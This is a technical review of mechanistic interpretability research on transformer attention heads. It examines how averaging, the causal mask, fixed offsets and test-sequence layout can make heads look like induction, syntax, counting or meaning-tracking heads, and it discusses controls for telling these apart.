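Layer normalization does not remove every effect of length. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, trained one-layer models to look up entries in lists of up to 16 items and tested them on lists of up to 16,384. Adding layer normalization directly after attention raised accuracy on the longest lists from 17.8% to 22.4%. It kept the overall spread of each output vector's entries more stable, but each entry still varied less across inputs as the lists grew longer. A component shared across inputs would produce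 this pattern, because rescaling a vector does not restore the differences between inputs that averaging has canceled.

### An induction head that favors recent tokens

Farrell's *'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes a case where this arithmetic may have produced an apparent preference. Farrell took a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and tested what its induction head does when the current token has appeared twice before, followed by a different token each time.

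Each test sequence had 13 tokens, numbered 0 to 12. Token A appeared at position 2, followed by B, then again at a later position, followed by C, and a third time at position 12. All the other tokens were random apart from a start marker. Farrell moved the second A from position 4 to position 10 and averaged the predictions over 2,000 random samples at each position. With the second A at positions 4 to 7, the model gave B and C similar probabilities. From position 8 on, the probability of C rose significantly while that of B stayed about the same. The induction head, L1H6, also attended more to C when it was closer to the end. (Head names count from zero, so L1H6 is the seventh head in the second layer.)

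This could reflect something specific to repeated tokens, so Farrell also ran sequences of random tokens through the model and averaged the head's attention patterns. The head still attended more to recent tokens than to early ones in sequences of 7 and 48 tokens, though the pattern was noisier at 48. The head therefore favors recent tokens even without a match, so the first experiment alone is not enough to conclude that it chooses the most recent match.

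Attention still rose toward the end of the random sequences after Farrell removed the learned position embeddings, which had been the obvious explanation. It also rose when Farrell set the outputs of almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads to zero. With only L0H1 active and no position embeddings, the curve was less smooth but still rose.

Farrell tentatively ("I think!") attributes the trend to averaging, which produces a shorter vector as the number of tokens grows. Most first-layer heads spread their attention over the random tokens, so they write a longer vector at position 2 than at position 50. L0H7 mostly attends to the query's own token, so its output shrinks much less. The keys differ in how many tokens preceded them when the first layer processed them. Dilution in the induction head itself can't explain the trend, because all the weights being compared belong to the same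 query and share the same denominator.

Whether later keys gain or lose attention depends on the learned query and key matrices as well as on shrinkage, even if averaging is the source of the trend. The earlier mixture example suggests how this could happen if the model normalizes the running vector. Suppose the match between the query and a token's own vector gives a score of 3, and the first-layer output contributes nothing on average. The score is then 2.45 for a key with a prefix of 2 tokens and 2.97 for one with a prefix of 50, so the later key gets 1.7 times the weight. If the match gave −3 instead, the earlier key would get more weight.

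*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* offers a rival explanation, attributing position information to the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors. When a head spreads its attention evenly, its outputs at positions 49 and 50 average almost the same tokens, so their cosine similarity is 0.99, compared with 0.20 for positions 2 and 50. An induction head could therefore favor recent keys because their vectors resemble the query's, regardless of vector length. Farrell's ablations don't distinguish the two explanations, because any remaining head that spreads its attention produces both effects. Rescaling every first-layer output vector to the same length would help, because the trend should largely disappear if it came from vector length.

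Farrell doubts that the model learned to use the trend, since another first-layer head, L0H4, writes position information that the induction head could have read instead. The experiments also don't show how much the trend matters in more complex text.

### Shrinking outputs in larger models

The same shrinkage appears in much larger models, at least in their early layers. Li, Boduljak and Zhou measured one entry of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. For each length $N$, they computed the entry's standard deviation over 100 sequences. With random tokens and no position encoding, it fell roughly as $N^{-0.5}$, in line with the derivation. It also fell clearly when they restored the position encoding and when they used real sentences, although neither case satisfies the independence assumption.

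They also prove that, for a fixed query in any trained head, the variance goes to zero as the sequence grows if the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary and the value vectors average to zero. This holds even if the head attends unevenly, because a finite vocabulary limits how high the scores can go. In a long enough sequence, the head therefore averages over many copies of both the tokens it strongly prefers and the others.

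Li, Jiang and colleagues measured the variance of early-layer outputs at each token position in Llama-2-7B. They used fully random tokens because a fixed start marker would have produced the same first output every time. The variance was much higher at the first token than anywhere else and dropped sharply over the following positions. Outputs also varied more in low-entropy heads than in high-entropy heads, so ranking heads by the size or variability of their outputs will partly rank them by how widely they spread their attention.

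An intervention showed that later heads respond to the difference. Li, Jiang and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, so that it averaged over only itself, like the first token in a text. Later tokens could still attend to it normally, and it became an attention sink. The same happened in Llama-3-8B. The token's position had not changed, so the number of tokens it attended to must have caused the change.

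In a second intervention, pushing the token's output further from the average value vector also turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor didn't. In this case, the output's distance from the average mattered, which complicates any explanation based on the output vector's length alone. Farrell's explanation concerns that length, so a follow-up on that model would need to vary length and distance from the average separately.

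These measurements all come from early layers. Chi and colleagues examined a trained model without position encodings and found that the lowest layer closely followed the predicted decline in variance, while higher layers deviated from it. They suggest that higher layers depend more on meaning. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule is therefore a reasonable first explanation to consider for position effects in a head that reads from the first few layers, but a weak one for those near the top of a model.

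### Position information from the causal mask

Researchers first studied this effect to explain how models without position encodings could work at all. Haviv and colleagues suspected that the causal mask was the source of position information. They found that their models had no position information beyond chance at the input but acquired it within four layers. The models also used this information, since shuffling the tokens before a prediction raised the loss from about 4 to about 11.

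Chi and colleagues proposed a specific mechanism the following year. They froze an untrained model with no position encodings, fed it random vectors, and trained a small classifier to predict each token's position. The classifier did better than guessing the middle of the sequence, and improved with the number of layers. Neither the model nor the input had any learned content, so the position information had to come from the architecture. They then derived the $1/m$ decline in output variance at position $m$. A model without a causal mask, such as BERT, has no such decline because every token reads the whole sequence.

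This mechanism gives much better information about early positions than late ones. Going from 2 tokens to 3 shortens an evenly weighted average by 18%, but going from 500 to 501 shortens it by 0.1%. Haviv and colleagues likewise found that predictions of position were accurate near the start of a sequence and became vaguer further in.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) argues that the causal mask is not a substitute for a full position encoding. In its experiments, small models were trained on tasks where the answer depended on either the beginning or the end of the sequence. Models with a causal mask and no position encoding could learn a bias toward the beginning but not toward the end. A classifier might still decode a token's approximate position from such a model, so successful decoding doesn't mean that the model can use that information for every purpose.

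Models with position encodings also use information from the mask. GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors, and its head L4H11 attends almost exclusively to the previous token. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten gives ten neighboring tokens the same vector, which should make it impossible to identify the previous token from those vectors alone. Yet L4H11's attention pattern and the model's output barely change. Performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

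Blocking earlier attention has a much larger effect. Preventing every fifth token from attending to the previous token in the first four layers disrupts L4H11's pattern, even with the original position vectors in place. The head apparently depends on information that earlier heads copy from one token to the next. It also works less well when two consecutive tokens are identical, which makes sense if it identifies the previous token partly by content.

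In L2H2, one of the earlier previous-token heads, scores instead rise with position but dip at the query's own token. The mask removes everything after the query, so the previous token has one of the highest remaining scores.

The GPT-2 result rules out fine-grained position vectors as the only source of L4H11's precision. Coarse position could still contribute, because averaging the vectors in groups of ten leaves the groups distinguishable. The shrinking average is an implausible replacement for them late in the text, where it differs by only a fraction of a percent between neighboring positions. "Position information without position embeddings" can therefore mean at least two things: a rough signal of how much text came before, and a precise link between neighboring tokens.

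### Heads that count characters

Some heads depend on length because their function is to count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has no direct access to the number of characters in a token or the width of the page, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

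Character-counting heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the current line contains so far. Line-width heads attend from one newline to the previous one and estimate the length of the line between them. Boundary heads then compare the two estimates.

Gurnee and colleagues begin with a toy version of a character-counting head. The head starts with all its attention on the newline at the start of the line, which serves as a sink. Each later token gets a small, fixed share $\alpha$, so after $j$ tokens the newline's weight is $1 - \alpha j$. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in the same direction, whose length is proportional to the token's character count. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the tokens so far have 4, 5 and 3 characters, the newline's weight is 0.85 and the output is 0.05 × 12, or 0.6.

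The output works as a count because the newline acts as a sink. An even average over the same three tokens would give 4, their average length, and would stay near 4 however long the line became. With the newline absorbing the remaining weight, each token's share stays the same and the output grows with the total length. Ordinary softmax dilution comes close to this by itself. If the newline's exponential is 100 and every other token's is 1, the newline's weight is 0.97 after 3 tokens and 0.83 after 20, while each token's weight falls only from 0.0097 to 0.0083. The newline's loss of weight would be misleading as a measure of focus, but here it can be used to track distance from the newline.

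Each real head attends almost entirely to the newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, rather than shifting away steadily. Head L0H1 stays on the newline for about 4 tokens. During that time, its output favors counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. After that, its output defaults to about 40 characters, adjusted downward if the tokens it attends to are short and upward if they are long.

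Other heads switch at different distances, so their combined output covers a longer range than any single head's output could. Five first-layer heads together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

### Why this counts as a function

An accurate prediction of character count doesn't show that the model uses the count. Chi and colleagues could predict position from an untrained network, which had not learned any functions. Gurnee and colleagues similarly note that a simple linear predictor reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 on their data, but that this alone didn't show how the model represents the count.

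The character count appears to be more than a by-product of the number of preceding tokens, because it restarts after every newline while the number of tokens keeps growing. The heads also correct for the length of individual tokens, which a simple effect of token count would not do. In addition, the same kind of prose was rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so a given token position could fall anywhere in a line.

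The causal evidence is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues identified the few directions in the model's internal vectors that vary most with character count and set the vectors' components along them to zero. Compared with removing the same number of random directions, this made predictions substantially worse only when the correct next token was a newline. This suggests that the model uses the count to break lines, and that the count is not just a side effect of averaging.

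Researchers also changed the model's internal character count without changing the text. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They subtracted the average internal vector for 42 characters and added the average for a different count, which changed whether the model predicted a newline. Limiting the change to six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

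The boundary heads are further evidence that the model uses the character count. Their weights fit the count's representation, which would be hard to explain if the count had no use. Their query and key matrices align a given character count with a slightly larger line width, so the heads attend strongly to the previous newline as the line approaches its limit. Several such heads respond at different distances from the limit.

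In a final test, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. In records of code changes, "@@" can mark a place where a line count should restart, and some of the heads attend to it there. Most of the 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones were mainly code symbols or delimiters, and they often drew attention away from the newline in the same heads.

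These experiments give stronger evidence for what the count does than for what any individual head does. The ablation removed directions that many heads contribute to, so the case for a particular head also depends on its attention pattern, weights and output.

A head with a well-supported function can have others. The line-width head, for example, also links the pieces of split words and years. Luger and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and the three behaviors formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. They treat this kind of analysis as a source of hypotheses, since clusters can differ in ways that don't affect attention. They are still fairly confident that the behaviors are distinct, and say a more direct test would be to split the head into separate heads that together reproduce the original.

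The additional label was also too broad. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two pieces, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not found this limit from the attention patterns or from their analysis of individual examples. "Line-width head" therefore accurately describes what the head does at newlines, but its average attention could differ between two sets of texts because of line lengths, the number of split words, or the number of years mentioned.

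## Heads that attend at a fixed distance and appear to track meaning

A fixed-offset head attends at a constant distance from the query, most often one token back. In English, the previous token is often the relevant one, because adjectives and articles usually come just before their nouns. In "She liked the marinated lamb", a head that always attends one token back attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that shows the lamb is meat. On a set of such sentences, the head would score perfectly as a detector of adjectives or word meaning, although it treats every pair of adjacent tokens the same way.

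### Syntax heads and the best fixed offset

By 2019, researchers looking for syntax heads were already checking how well a fixed offset alone could predict grammatical relations. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested all 144 heads of BERT-base, a model whose tokens can attend in both directions. For each word, they treated the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical partner, and checked these predictions against parsed newspaper text. They compared each head with a baseline that always picked the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word, using the best offset for each type of relation.

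Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison on BERT-large in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, using different parsed sentences and counting links in either direction. The table gives the percentage of links that the best head and the fixed offset each found.

| Relation | BERT-base, best head | BERT-base, fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | BERT-large, fixed offset |
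|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object ("chased the dog") | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Article and noun ("the dog") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Subject and verb ("dogs bark") | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies ("very old") | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Adjective and noun ("old dog") | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Noun and noun ("dog food") | 70.4 | 70.2 | – | – |

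The heads that link verbs to their objects clearly do more than attend at a fixed offset. The distance between a verb and its object varies, so no single offset finds more than about 40% of the pairs, and the best heads find more than twice as many. For adjectives, position alone could account for most of a head's accuracy. For noun pairs, the best head beats the best fixed offset by only 0.2 points, a negligible lead that the best of 144 heads could gain by chance.

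Testing a head on a single relation can also be misleading. In BERT-base, the same head scored highest for noun pairs, adjectives and two kinds of auxiliary verb, all relations in which the best fixed offset is the next word. For the auxiliaries of passive verbs, such as "was" in "was quickly eaten", the head scored 82.5%, while always choosing the next word scored only 40.5%, so the head must do more than attend to the next word. The noun pairs alone would suggest that it is just a next-word head.

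Htut and colleagues also tested a BERT with random weights, which found 11.1% of the adjective links. The trained model found 84.0%, only 5.3 points more than the 78.7% found by always guessing the most common offset. Random weights are a poor control for position because an untrained head has not learned to attend at any particular offset.

Neither study found a head that handled syntax in general. The best head in BERT-base found 34.5% of all links, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

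Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used the baseline to label heads in translation models. A head is "positional" if its largest weight falls at one offset at least 90% of the time. It is "syntactic" if its accuracy on some relation is at least 10% higher than that of the most common offset. In their English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object scored 78%, against 41% for the offset, so it counted as syntactic. The best head for finding a noun's adjective did not, because it scored 74% against 72%. The best head for finding the noun an adjective modifies scored 82% and did count.

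The rule's "10%" could mean percentage points or relative improvement. The adjective head in BERT-base beats its baseline by 7.3 percentage points, or 10.7% in relative terms, so it passes only on the relative reading. For verb particles, such as "up" in "give up", the fixed offset already scores 91.4%, so no head could pass on either reading. Yet the best BERT-base head scored 99.1%, which removes about nine tenths of the baseline's errors. Reporting the accuracies of the head and the baseline is more informative than reporting only whether the head passed.

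The baseline also has to come from the same text as the head's score. For subjects and verbs, Voita and colleagues measured a baseline of 35% on their main dataset and 45% on film subtitles. Distance also affects other evidence about syntax. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained probes to reconstruct sentence structure from the internal vectors of five models. The probes' accuracy dropped steeply as the distance between related words grew to a few words, then leveled off.

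All these comparisons work only if the distance to the related word varies. If the word is always adjacent, the fixed offset scores 100% and no head can score higher.

### A head that seemed to resolve ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, faced this problem when they looked for heads that help a model determine the meaning of ambiguous nouns. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the ambiguous noun, and tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters and only 24 heads, and 52% for Pythia-410M.

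They then measured each head's attention from the ambiguous noun to the disambiguating word, or cue. In Pythia-14M, the second head in layer 3, written (3,2), gave the cue an average weight of 0.76, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. During training, attention to the cue in (3,2) and its neighbor (3,1) rose at about the same time as the model improved at the task.

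In all of these sentences, the cue is the word just before the noun, so a one-back head would also score highly. The timing doesn't separate the two explanations either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked one-back attention in nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes and found that it emerged at around step 1,000 in all of them. Rivière and Trott saw disambiguation improve sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Heads that attend one token back would therefore correlate with performance over training whether or not they respond to meaning.

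Their first control was to subtract each head's general tendency to attend one token back. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, Trott defines this as

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1},$$

the average weight that tokens give to the token before them. Rivière and Trott subtracted this average from the head's attention to the cue in each sentence, then tested at each training checkpoint whether the difference was reliably above zero.

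The paper's text lists both (3,1) and (3,2) as passing in Pythia-14M, but according to a figure caption, only (3,2) was still significant at the final checkpoint. Both statements can be true if (3,1) passed only earlier in training. So for the finished model, the subtraction test favors (3,2).

A head passes if it attends more strongly from the noun to the cue than it does, on average, from a token to the one before it. Such a head may be tracking meaning, but it could also be a one-back head that is stronger when the query is a noun. Position also affects the comparison. In a sentence of five tokens with the noun last, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the cue a weight of 0.20, while its average one-back weight is 0.32, because earlier queries have fewer keys. The subtraction is therefore biased against heads with diffuse attention. Comparing the noun with other words at the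 same position would avoid this bias.

### Moving the cue

A more direct test is to move the cue. In 310 sentences, Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase with little meaning between the cue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The cue is now three tokens back and "of" is one back, so a head that tracks the cue and a head that tracks the offset should attend to different words.

The results reversed those of the subtraction test. Head (3,2) attended mainly to the last inserted word, as a one-back head would. Only head (3,1) continued to attend to the cue, and its attention developed over training much as it had with the original sentences.

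Dilution is too weak to explain what happened to (3,2). Adding two tokens to a five-token sentence would lower an evenly spread weight from 1/5 to 1/7, but it would not move a head's attention to the adjacent word. The choice of inserted words is a more serious concern. Several heads in other layers, which had ignored the cue when it was adjacent, attended strongly to the end of the inserted phrase. Rivière and Trott suggest that these heads may respond to very common words such as "of". Varying the last inserted word would show whether a response to common words also contributes to the behavior of (3,2).

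The phrase also changes the grammar, since "friendly" now modifies "sort", so a head that strictly followed the link between adjective and noun could lose the cue. Head (3,1) found the cue despite both changes, which is more informative than a failure would have been.

A third test used a different part of speech as the cue. A verb disambiguated a noun, as in "He swung the bat", or a noun disambiguated a verb, as in "The pond was drained". In Pythia-14M, almost entirely different heads attended to the two kinds of cue, most of them in layer 6. The original heads played little part, except possibly (3,1) early in training. In both examples the cue is two tokens back, so distance changes along with part of speech, and a one-back head would fail for the same reason as before. Distance is a less likely explanation for (3,1), which had passed the test with the inserted phrase.

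The label "disambiguation head" is therefore too broad for either head. Head (3,2) is better described as a one-back head that may be stronger for some pairs of words. Head (3,1) tracks some cues across a short gap, mainly adjectives and other modifiers that come before a noun.

The larger model, Pythia-410M, had more robust heads. Of its 384 heads, 11 passed the subtraction test. Heads such as (1,7), (1,14), (6,4) and (24,8) still attended to the cue after the insertion, and (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) did so for cues of different parts of speech. Head (1,14) did well on all three tests and ranked among the top heads on an index that averages the test results with each head's link to performance during training.

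Even so, head (1,14) is in the first layer, where a token's vector contains no information about the surrounding words. It can respond to the words "marinated" and "lamb" and to the distance between them, but it cannot determine which sense of "lamb" the sentence calls for. It might attend from any noun to a nearby descriptive word. Rivière and Trott do not settle whether their heads are specific to ambiguous words, and suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork".

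Head numbers don't carry over between models. When Rivière and Trott repeated the search in nine other training runs of Pythia-14M, the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

### Important heads with the wrong label

Rivière and Trott also tested whether the model needed these heads. They set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, so the heads could still write an average of the visible tokens but not select tokens by content. For comparison, they did the same to two other heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M. Disabling the target heads reduced the explained variation in human ratings by 0.03 more than disabling the comparison heads. This is a large effect because the intact model reaches only 0.15, and the extra loss was about 21 percentage points relative to that performance.

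Head (3,1) mattered more for disambiguation early in training. Head (3,2), which attends to the adjacent word, mattered more later, even though it doesn't track the cue when the cue moves.

These results are consistent because the ablations used only the original sentences, where the cue is always the preceding word. A one-back head therefore supplies the information the task requires, and disabling it hurts performance whether it selects the word for its meaning or its position. The ablation shows that the head's attention contributes to the task on these sentences. Testing whether the head selects by meaning or position requires sentences in which the cue is not the preceding word, and ideally an ablation on those sentences too. Rivière and Trott could not run that ablation because they had no human ratings for the modified sentences.

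Voita and colleagues found that positional heads were among the most important in their translation models. When they removed heads gradually, the positional and syntactic ones remained longest. A positional head can still be important, since many tasks depend on knowing which word came just before.

In Pythia-410M, the ablation effect averaged about 0.001 across layers and disappeared in the layer that performed best. So although the heads' labels were better supported in this larger model, there was weaker evidence that the heads mattered. Rivière and Trott suggest that because the larger model has 16 times as many heads, several may do overlapping work.

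Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, report a similar gap for GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had used the 10% rule to identify four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects, so these heads had already outperformed the fixed-offset baseline. Timkey and Linzen used sentences such as "The woman by the window is", where the word just before the verb is not the subject. They forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "window", then checked whether the model preferred a continuation that suits a woman ("amused") or a window ("dusty").

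The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 means that the model treats "woman" as the subject and 0 means that it treats "window" as the subject. The model still favored the real subject. On this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than the effect of redirecting four random heads, although a second measure, based on all possible next words, did show a difference. The fixed-offset baseline had ruled out a simple positional explanation of the attention pattern, but the model could evidently identify the subject without these heads. The evidence comes from 48 sentences of one type in one small model.

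### Splitting attention into position and content

Instead of testing one offset at a time, a researcher can try to separate a head's preference for certain positions from its preference for certain words. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, does this for the first layer of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector, so a first-layer key is roughly the sum of a content part and a position part. The attention score is then also a sum of two parts. The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product, and the weight on token $i$ becomes

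$$a_i = \frac{p_i\, c_i}{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the exponential of the content score. The values $p_i$, which add up to 1, form the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same word.

A kernel can explain how a head passes the subtraction test but fails the insertion test. Suppose a head's kernel is 0.80 for the previous token, 0.10 for the token two back, and 0.05 each for the token three back and the query itself. Every word has a content factor of 1 except the cue, which has 4. A second head has a kernel of 0.25 at each of the same four positions and a content factor of 12 for the cue.

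| Head | Weight on "friendly" in "liked the friendly lamb" | Weight on "friendly" in "friendly sort of lamb" |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel favors the previous token, cue factor 4 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Even kernel, cue factor 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first head gives 0.80 to the previous token when no cue is present and 0.94 to the cue when there is one, so it would pass the subtraction test. After the insertion, it gives 0.70 to "of". Rivière and Trott found these results for (3,2), and a mild preference for the cue on top of a strong one-back preference is enough to produce them. The first head also looks like the better cue detector on the original sentences.

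Gibson found three kinds of kernel in GPT-2's first layer. Some favor the nearest tokens, some decline slowly with distance, and some are nearly even over the whole text. Their shapes depended only weakly on the query token and its position, so a head's kernel can be described without specifying a query.

The split is approximate because layer normalization rescales content and position together. For the six heads Gibson studied most closely, the approximate attention pattern typically differed from the real one in where it placed about 5% of the attention. All six have slowly declining kernels and respond weakly to content, so together they produce something like a running summary of recent words. Gibson used this summary to predict which neurons respond to the type of text, including one that distinguishes British from American spelling. The predicted contributions from the six heads had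 a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones.

A kernel can also serve as a baseline for an individual head. The usual baseline puts all the attention on one offset, while a kernel gives the weight expected at every distance. If a head attends to adjectives no more than its kernel predicts, position is enough to explain the pattern. Any excess must come from the content factors, though these may reflect something as simple as word frequency.

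In deeper layers, the split is harder to justify because the vectors already contain the outputs of earlier heads. Some of those outputs carry position information that depends on the text, such as the links between neighboring tokens that let a previous-token head work without precise position vectors. A researcher can still estimate a kernel by averaging a head's keys at each position over many texts. This assumes that the average content is the same at every position, which is false for the first few tokens if one of them is an attention sink.

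### Rotary models

Rotary encoding rotates the content vectors, so there is no separate position vector to subtract, and the effect of distance depends on the query and key. Gibson points out that a rotary head could in principle attend more to one word than another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. It might then look like an induction head at some positions and perform a different function at others. A preliminary look at the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, did not rule this out.

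Rotary heads can nevertheless be almost purely positional. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports such heads in Gemma 7B, including one in the first layer that attends to the previous token. These heads rely on the entries that rotate fastest, by up to one radian per token. If all the keys point the same way before rotation, regardless of the words, and the query is turned by one extra step, the query lines up with the key one token back. Its cosine with that key is 1, compared with 0.54 for the keys on either side, and a large enough multiplier gives that key nearly all of the attention.

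The slowest entries turn by about one ten-thousandth of a radian per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that lowers the cosine between two aligned vectors from 1 to 0.995, so distance has almost no effect on a match on content. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma uses these entries for meaning.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, summarizes this difference in one number per head, without running the model on any text. The method writes the matrix that produces the score as a fixed part $G$, which ignores distance, plus a part $P(\Delta)$, which changes with the distance $\Delta$. It then averages their relative size over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on:

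$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\lVert P(\Delta)\rVert^2}{\lVert G\rVert^2}.$$

In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower $\rho$, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. A lower $\rho$ makes sense for heads that match content at any distance.

Bento stresses that $\rho$ measures how much a head can use position, not how much it does. A high value is a reason to run an insertion test, but doesn't show that the head attends at a fixed offset. A value of zero rules out a direct effect of the rotation at the distances tested, though the head could still get positional information from the vectors it reads.

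Some rotary models make it easier to separate the effects of position and content because they rotate only part of each query and key. Pythia rotates a quarter of the entries, so each attention score is the sum of a rotated part and an unrotated part, and a researcher can recompute the attention from either part alone. With only the unrotated part, a head that uses the rotation to attend at a fixed offset would lose its pattern, while a head that matches content at any distance could keep it.

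## How test sequences shape induction and retrieval scores

In the sentences about marinated lamb, a head that always attended one token back seemed to track meaning because the relevant word was always one token back. Tests for induction heads and retrieval heads can create the same problem at longer distances. They use artificial text, so the researcher knows which token a head should attend to, but the layout also determines how far back that token is.

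### One distance for every target

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens. The first is prefix matching, the paper's name for the characteristic attention pattern. The second is copying, which means the head's output makes the model more likely to predict the attended token. Researchers often measure only prefix matching and call the result an induction score or prefix-matching score.

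Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, take a block of $N$ random tokens, append an exact copy, and compute

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

Each term is the attention weight from a query in the second copy to its target. The token at position $i$ appeared earlier at position $i-N$, so the head should attend to the next token, at $i-N+1$.

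If $N$ is 50, position 51 repeats position 1, so its target is position 2. The target for position 52 is position 3, and so on up to position 99, whose target is position 50. All 49 targets are 49 tokens back, and they form a single diagonal in a plot of the attention weights. A head that always attends 49 tokens back would get a perfect score of 1 without matching any tokens.

The formula implies that a head could score high by attending a fixed distance back, but that is no reason to think high-scoring heads usually work this way. The head would have to attend at almost exactly the right distance. If it spread its attention evenly over distances of 40 to 59 tokens, it would score only 0.05. Spreading it over 48 to 50 tokens would give 0.33, enough to pass the threshold of 0.3 in *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026). Very short blocks are riskier. With a block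 of two tokens, as in A B A B, the target is the previous token, and heads that attend one token back are common.

### Moving the target

Researchers can distinguish a head that matches tokens from one that attends at a fixed distance by varying the block length, inserting unrelated tokens between the two copies, or measuring the same diagonal on text without repetition. The table shows how three simple heads would score. The induction head gives its target an attention score of 5 and every other key 0. The last column uses 100 different tokens, with the same queries and the same distance of 49.

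| Head | 50 tokens, repeated | 60 tokens, repeated | 50 tokens, repeated after a gap of 20 | 100 tokens, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 49 tokens back | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Induction head | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Even over all keys | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The text without repeats is the simplest control, because the queries keep their positions and prefix sizes. Subtracting each head's score on this text from its original score leaves 0 for the fixed-distance head and 0.66 for the induction head.

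A gap increases the prefix size as well as the distance, and the larger prefix lowers the induction head's score from 0.67 to 0.61. Putting the 20 extra tokens before the first block in the comparison sequence would give the queries the same prefix size in both versions, and the example head would then score 0.61 in each. A real head might still score lower with the gap if its matching weakens with distance, so a moderate drop doesn't disqualify it, but a drop to the even head's score would.

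Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, varied the block length when scoring the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters. They used 100 random sequences, with blocks of 25 to 223 tokens that each appeared four times. They chose this range because the model accepts long inputs, but varying the length also keeps heads that always attend the same distance back from scoring high. Under their scoring rule, such a head could average no more than about 0.013 over the 100 lengths. The average still doesn't show whether a head matches well in short blocks and poorly in long ones, so reporting the score at each length would be more informative.

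Bajaj and colleagues scored heads only at $N = 1{,}000$, where every target is 999 tokens back. Their main experiment uses a shorter distance. It presents 500 random words, then repeats one from the middle, so the word to copy is 249 tokens back. Ablating the 100 highest-scoring heads in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B reduced that word's probability to 0.0002, compared with 0.004 after ablating only the top head. Ablating random heads usually increased the probability in the models they tested. A head that only attends 999 tokens back would have no target in a 501-token sequence, so at least some of the ablated heads must do something else, though the result doesn't show which ones.

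A head can pass these controls and still use position. *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes in a footnote that a model with position embeddings could find the earlier copy, add one to its position, and attend there. Such a head would pass all three controls because it would still have to find the match. The better-known mechanism also relies on position, because an earlier head has to attend one token back and record which token came before. In one of Fittschen and colleagues' models, disabling part of the first layer cut a previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03, and the score of an induction head in a later layer fell from 0.70 to 0.03.

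### The lengths that studies use

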